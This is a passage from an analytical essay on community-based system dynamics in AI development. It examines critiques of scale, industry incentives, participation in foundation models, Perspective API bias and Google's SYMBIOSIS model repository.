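Differences can also disappear when researchers combine diagrams. Hayward, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Tools and analytic techniques to synthesise community knowledge in CBPR*, tested a related online method with a group of community members. They merged the causal diagrams, then used network analysis to help produce a smaller summary model. A summary is easier to communicate, but it could easily omit a cause that only one person mentioned, and that person may be the only one in the group who has experienced it.

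Defenders of CBSD can reasonably answer that drawing a diagram forces people to state their assumptions, so a dissenter can point to the arrow they reject, which is harder to do with a vague report of a meeting. Simulation also lets dissenters test assumptions. For example, someone who doubted that people remember deaths for twice as long as successes could change that number and rerun the Data for Black Lives model to see whether it mattered.

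That model also preserved a difference between Black and White Americans' experience that a single average would have hidden, but the participants agreed about this difference. Kuhlberg and colleagues report long discussion followed by agreement, and do not mention anyone who remained unconvinced. They thought, plausibly, that the small calls encouraged deeper discussion, but agreement among so few people is weak evidence of what Black Americans in general believe. Birhane and colleagues warn that the word "community" can hide differences in power, and a confident organiser or a public health expert may have more influence on a call than a patient does.

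Neither the May 2020 paper nor the project paper describes a way to record a minority view, and the notation has no symbol for a disputed arrow. A group using CBSD could still publish two diagrams, or one diagram with a list of objections. Either would make it harder for a company to claim an agreement that never existed.

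## Can the method survive a company's need for scale?

Even if a company gave participants real influence, a workshop would still involve one group in one place, while a successful product spreads far beyond them. Sloane and colleagues make this argument in the 2022 version of their critique, where they define scale as the ability to earn more revenue for each unit of cost. Technology companies achieve this by taking a product to new uses and markets. Machine learning suits this plan because a model trained on a limited dataset can make predictions in new settings at little extra cost.

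The data came from a particular context, and so did any advice the company took. A company may find consultation worth paying for early in development, but it later expects the product to spread without new costs, so the people it consulted become a smaller and smaller share of those affected. Sloane and colleagues conclude that this reduces the value of early participation unless the company budgets for more. In the meantime, new users compensate for the missing consultation without pay, by supplying corrections or putting up with errors.

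Another copy of a software product costs almost nothing, but CBSD takes as long with each new group as it did with the first. The Data for Black Lives calls took six hours in all with one small group. If a company sold a diagnostic tool in 40 countries and held the same calls with three communities in each, it would need 720 hours of calls, plus the organisers' modelling work between calls.

How well CBSD scales depends on how much of a community's model holds true elsewhere. Medical spending will understate need wherever poor patients struggle to reach a doctor, so that part of a diagram would be useful in many countries, while a part based on memories of the Tuskegee study would not. System dynamics has an advantage here because a new group can keep a model's structure and change its values, or redraw the parts that don't fit. But identifying those parts takes people who know the new place.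 Reuse should therefore shorten later workshops but not replace them, though this is an inference from how the models work, and neither Martin nor the critics have tested it.

### Incentives inside AI companies

In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) asked people in the AI industry what stops them from involving the public. The researchers worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that takes no money from technology companies. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they held 12 hour-long video interviews, nine with practitioners at commercial AI labs and three with outside experts. They had sent 47 personal invitations, and 12 people explicitly declined, a couple of them because of burnout. Many of those who agreed were already interested in participation, so the sample probably makes the industry look keener on it than it is.

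Even these interviewees reported little participation. They mostly listed methods they had heard of, most often asking outside experts for feedback on a product. Many said that practitioners lacked the skills for long engagements with communities, and it was often unclear whose job such work was. Those who wanted to reduce bias had to present their plans as a way to increase revenue. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and said that five years of bad headlines about the industry had not affected share prices or revenue.

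Money is only part of the obstacle. A company that could afford 120 workshops might have nobody responsible for running them, and might keep the results private because it regarded its methods as intellectual property. Most interviewees wanted regulation to change these incentives. Two suggested borrowing from the US approval process for medical devices, which requires patient involvement. Another expected companies to look for ways around any rules.

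Groves and colleagues also discuss Martin's method directly, but only in one sentence, which complains that the May 2020 paper offers "only... cursory detail" on how to carry it out. This criticism is fair, but they are less accurate when they describe the method's purpose as refining models, because Martin wants communities involved before a model exists.

They then use Arnstein's ladder of participation to rank the methods that interviewees mentioned. They place CBSD among the "degrees of tokenism", with co-design and user testing, and rank citizens' juries higher, as a form of citizen power, but don't explain why. The low ranking matches Martin's 2020 plan, which gave participants no power over the product, but a citizens' jury has none either unless the company agrees to follow its verdict. CBSD's inclusion shows that at least one interviewee knew of it, but not that any company had used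 it.

### General-purpose models

Martin designed his approach for systems with one known purpose, such as scoring patients. Companies now also build foundation models, which they train on large general datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that these models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far the people affected can shape them. They do not cite Martin, but their argument raises a serious difficulty for CBSD, because a CBSD group starts by plotting a trend that worries its members, and a model meant for many tasks has no single trend to plot.

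Suresh and colleagues reviewed existing efforts to bring outside input into foundation models.

| Kind of input | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback for training | Usually crowdworkers or contractors | Compare pairs of the model's outputs |
| Rulesets | Members of the public, sometimes a representative sample | Propose, discuss or vote on principles |
| Red teaming | Outside experts | Probe the model for weaknesses and harmful abilities |
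| Work with one field or group | For example, disabled people, health workers or artists | Identify risks and uses, and occasionally help build tests or datasets |

They placed nearly all of these efforts at the lower levels of Delgado and colleagues' scale, which runs from consultation to ownership. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, for instance, about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a language model. The developers kept the principles that drew wide agreement and dropped divisive ones, such as those on whether the model should put individual or collective good first.

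Suresh and colleagues attribute the ceiling on participation partly to corporate control. A few wealthy companies build most foundation models and have little reason to share decisions with communities when the law doesn't hold them liable for what others do with the models. Working with advocacy groups can also expose the companies to criticism.

The other cause is generality, which would remain even if a government or a university built the model. Developers who want universal rules have to ask abstract questions. A high-school teacher may have little to say about whether a model should put respect above clarity, but a lot to say about an AI tutor in their own classroom. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees had run into the same problem in a project where members of the public discussed the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The project lacked focus, and the company saw little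 use in it.

As a remedy, Suresh and colleagues propose moving participation closer to where people use the technology. They imagine a "subfloor" of data, rules and governance for a whole field, run by bodies such as non-profits, unions or local governments, with a "surface" layer on top for each tool. In their medical example, patient organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects to improve a shared transcription model, and name the risks that auditors should check. Patients and staff at each clinic then decide whether they want the tool.

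CBSD seems well suited to this arrangement. Patient groups could build a causal model of one field, and each clinic could revise it for its own patients instead of starting from scratch. The clinic's right to refuse would also fill a gap in Martin's 2020 plan. But the case studies are hypothetical, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that the extra layers make it harder to say who is responsible for harm. They also worry that powerful companies could co-opt a subfloor, and that one with a very broad scope could concentrate power again.

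### Two ways for participation to grow

Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, think the conflict is real but avoidable. They find that commercial AI and community methods differ in three respects:

- Companies centralise development, while participatory projects distribute it.
- Companies work with publics they can calculate, while community projects work with publics that identify themselves.
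- Companies value public input for what it does for them, while the participatory tradition also values it for its own sake.

They do not think any of this is inevitable. They argue that commercial AI grew because companies invested heavily in infrastructure, and that participation could grow if someone invested in infrastructure for it. *Participatory AI* (2025), which takes a Scandinavian approach, repeats their argument and finds that some participatory research has already grown beyond small local projects. Young adds in an essay for Tech Policy Press that communities can direct developers to real problems, which makes the technology more valuable.

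Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, argue nearly the opposite. Commenting on an OpenAI programme for public input, they want participation to involve specific communities with concrete problems and to give those communities a stake in the outcome, such as ownership of data or models. In their 2025 revision, they suggest that technology companies should perhaps not run such efforts.

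The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because participation can grow in two ways. A project can add groups that each contribute their own knowledge, as the African translation network Masakhane did. This preserves context, but each new group adds to the cost. A company can also apply one group's contribution to more and more people, which is cheap but loses context in the way Sloane and colleagues describe.

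CBSD has a limited record of growing by adding people. The people who attended the Data for Black Lives learning lab later ran a much larger workshop. Martin's later work at Google has focused more on making communities' knowledge reusable.

### SCOUTS and the Perspective API

In his 2023 article, Martin describes a "problem understanding chasm" between developers and communities. Developers tend to understand a social problem through numbers, while the people who live with it understand it through experience. SCOUTS, the team he headed, wanted to close the gap with "scalable, trustworthy societal context knowledge". It would collect communities' causal theories, organise them with the scheme of agents, precepts and artifacts from the 2020 companion paper, and build them into developers' tools. Martin hoped this would eventually let Google produce and use such knowledge on a global scale.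 Google Research wants the knowledge to be useful to machine learning systems as well as to people.

Keeping the workshops local and using only their results elsewhere is an indirect answer to the scale argument. But structured knowledge is a kind of dataset, and can lose its context like any other. Martin calls societal context dynamic, contested and subjective, so a stored version of it will go out of date and may have recorded only one side of a dispute.

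With philosopher David Kinney and computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Martin organised a closed working group at the Santa Fe Institute on how much detail a representation of society needs. Too little detail leads to irresponsible systems, and too much makes the representation unusable. The announcement lists scientists, philosophers and AI practitioners as participants but no community members, which is a little surprising given Martin's view that community members understand these problems best.

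Martin names the Perspective API as the product that used the team's approach. The tool, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores online comments for toxicity. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that the model did well on test data, but users found that it wrongly flagged comments containing identity terms. An audit showed that most training comments with terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic. VentureBeat describes a 2019 University of Washington study in which the tool was more likely to rate tweets in "Black-aligned English" as offensive.

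Martin reports that Jigsaw used SCOUTS's structured knowledge while preparing data and evaluating the model, in order to reduce bias on a larger scale. VentureBeat put the tool's traffic at 500 million requests a day, which suggests that the approach can reach a widely used product. But the case is not evidence for CBSD, because Martin mentions no community workshop or causal diagram and doesn't say how much the bias fell. Jigsaw also did this work after problem formulation, when it had already decided to predict toxicity. A community consulted earlier might have asked whether a single score could work for people who use a reclaimed slur among themselves.

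Perspective also spread beyond the comment sections Jigsaw built it for. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to check the output of language models and to remove harmful training data. Any remaining bias against a dialect could then leave the models with less of that dialect to learn from, though Tech Brew does not report that this happened. People consulted about comment moderation would not have had a chance to consider this risk.

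### SYMBIOSIS

In *SYMBIOSIS* (March 2025), the Google researchers Sethi, Martin and Klu went further towards reusing models. They presented a platform that lets people search existing system dynamics models and build new ones without learning the notation. It has a repository of models, software that reads diagrams, and an assistant that people can question in ordinary language.

The repository draws on published research papers and the model files that accompany them. Software converts both into a searchable form and sorts the papers by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health or less inequality. The classifier that does the sorting achieved a precision of 0.86, which means that 86% of the labels it assigned were correct. Its recall was 0.67, so it found about two-thirds of the labels it should have assigned. The F1 score combines the two:

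F1 = 2 × (0.86 × 0.67) ÷ (0.86 + 0.67) ≈ 0.75

This is good enough for browsing, but a developer who searched by goal alone could miss many relevant papers. Sethi and colleagues blame the training data, whose labels came from keyword searches.

Many models exist only as pictures in a paper, so the team prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal Google model, with instructions and a few examples to convert images of causal loop diagrams into structured lists. Each list contains the variables, the arrows between them with their plus or minus signs, and the loops.

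A single misread sign changes a loop's type, because a loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing and one with an even number is reinforcing. In the balancing loop from the 2020 lending example, only the arrow from defaults to credit score has a minus sign. If the software read that minus as a plus, the loop would become reinforcing, and a lender could conclude that more defaults lead to higher scores and more loans.

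Sethi and colleagues give no accuracy figure for this task. They found the model's performance limited and expected a smaller image model trained for it to do better. Google has since replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash with more capable models, so its weaknesses are little guide to how well current software would read the same diagrams.

The assistant, also based on Gemini, answers questions about a paper or model and converts plain descriptions of problems into diagrams and back. Sethi and colleagues gave it only "cursory tests". They warn that language models make things up in almost every kind of task, and call a proper evaluation an important next step. A brief search found nothing by or about Martin or SCOUTS dated after March 2025, so it is unclear whether anyone on the team did that evaluation or what Martin was working on in late 2026. Undated pages from Google Research and Data for Black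 Lives don't resolve either point, though the latter's biography, *Donald Martin, Jr*, calls him the head of SCOUTS.

### What a library of models can replace

Sethi and colleagues describe the platform as rooted in CBSD and hope that communities will use it to explore and build models. With it, a group could start from an existing model, for example of clinic access, instead of a blank page, and someone who missed the workshop could ask what a diagram means. If this cut the time each group needs, a company could involve more groups. These benefits are plausible, but the paper reports no trial with a community.

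It also gives much attention to another audience, machine learning practitioners, who could explore "existing community knowledge" before defining a problem, without first learning system dynamics. They could do this without meeting anyone from the community, which is the loss of context that Sloane and colleagues warned about. The repository's research papers also may not contain "community knowledge", since experts can build and publish a system dynamics model without a community's help. Sethi and colleagues cite none of the critics of participation discussed here and do not address this objection.

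A participant who relies on the language-model assistant doesn't need to learn the notation, so they can't easily tell when a diagram misrepresents what they meant. The assistant also becomes the kind of intermediary that Martin had said CBSD does without. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but the participant would still have to trust the diagram.

Sethi and colleagues also propose using the repository to fine-tune conversational AI so that its answers reflect community perspectives. The AI would then be another proxy for community members, in addition to those that Delgado and colleagues found in participatory projects. A developer could ask a chatbot what patients think about screening and get a fluent answer based on a model that patients had never seen.

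The platform's effect on participation probably depends on what a team would have done without it. Judging by Groves and colleagues' interviews, many teams would have consulted nobody. For them, a library of causal models would be an improvement, and it might have shown the developers of the health-risk algorithm that access to care affects spending. But a team that had been considering a workshop could treat the library as a cheaper substitute, and managers who already doubt the value of participation would have a new reason to refuse to fund one. A company could reduce that risk by treating a stored model as a starting point and paying people in each new place to revise it. As Sethi and colleagues describe it, the platform has no procedure for a community to correct or withdraw a model, or to find out that a developer has used it.
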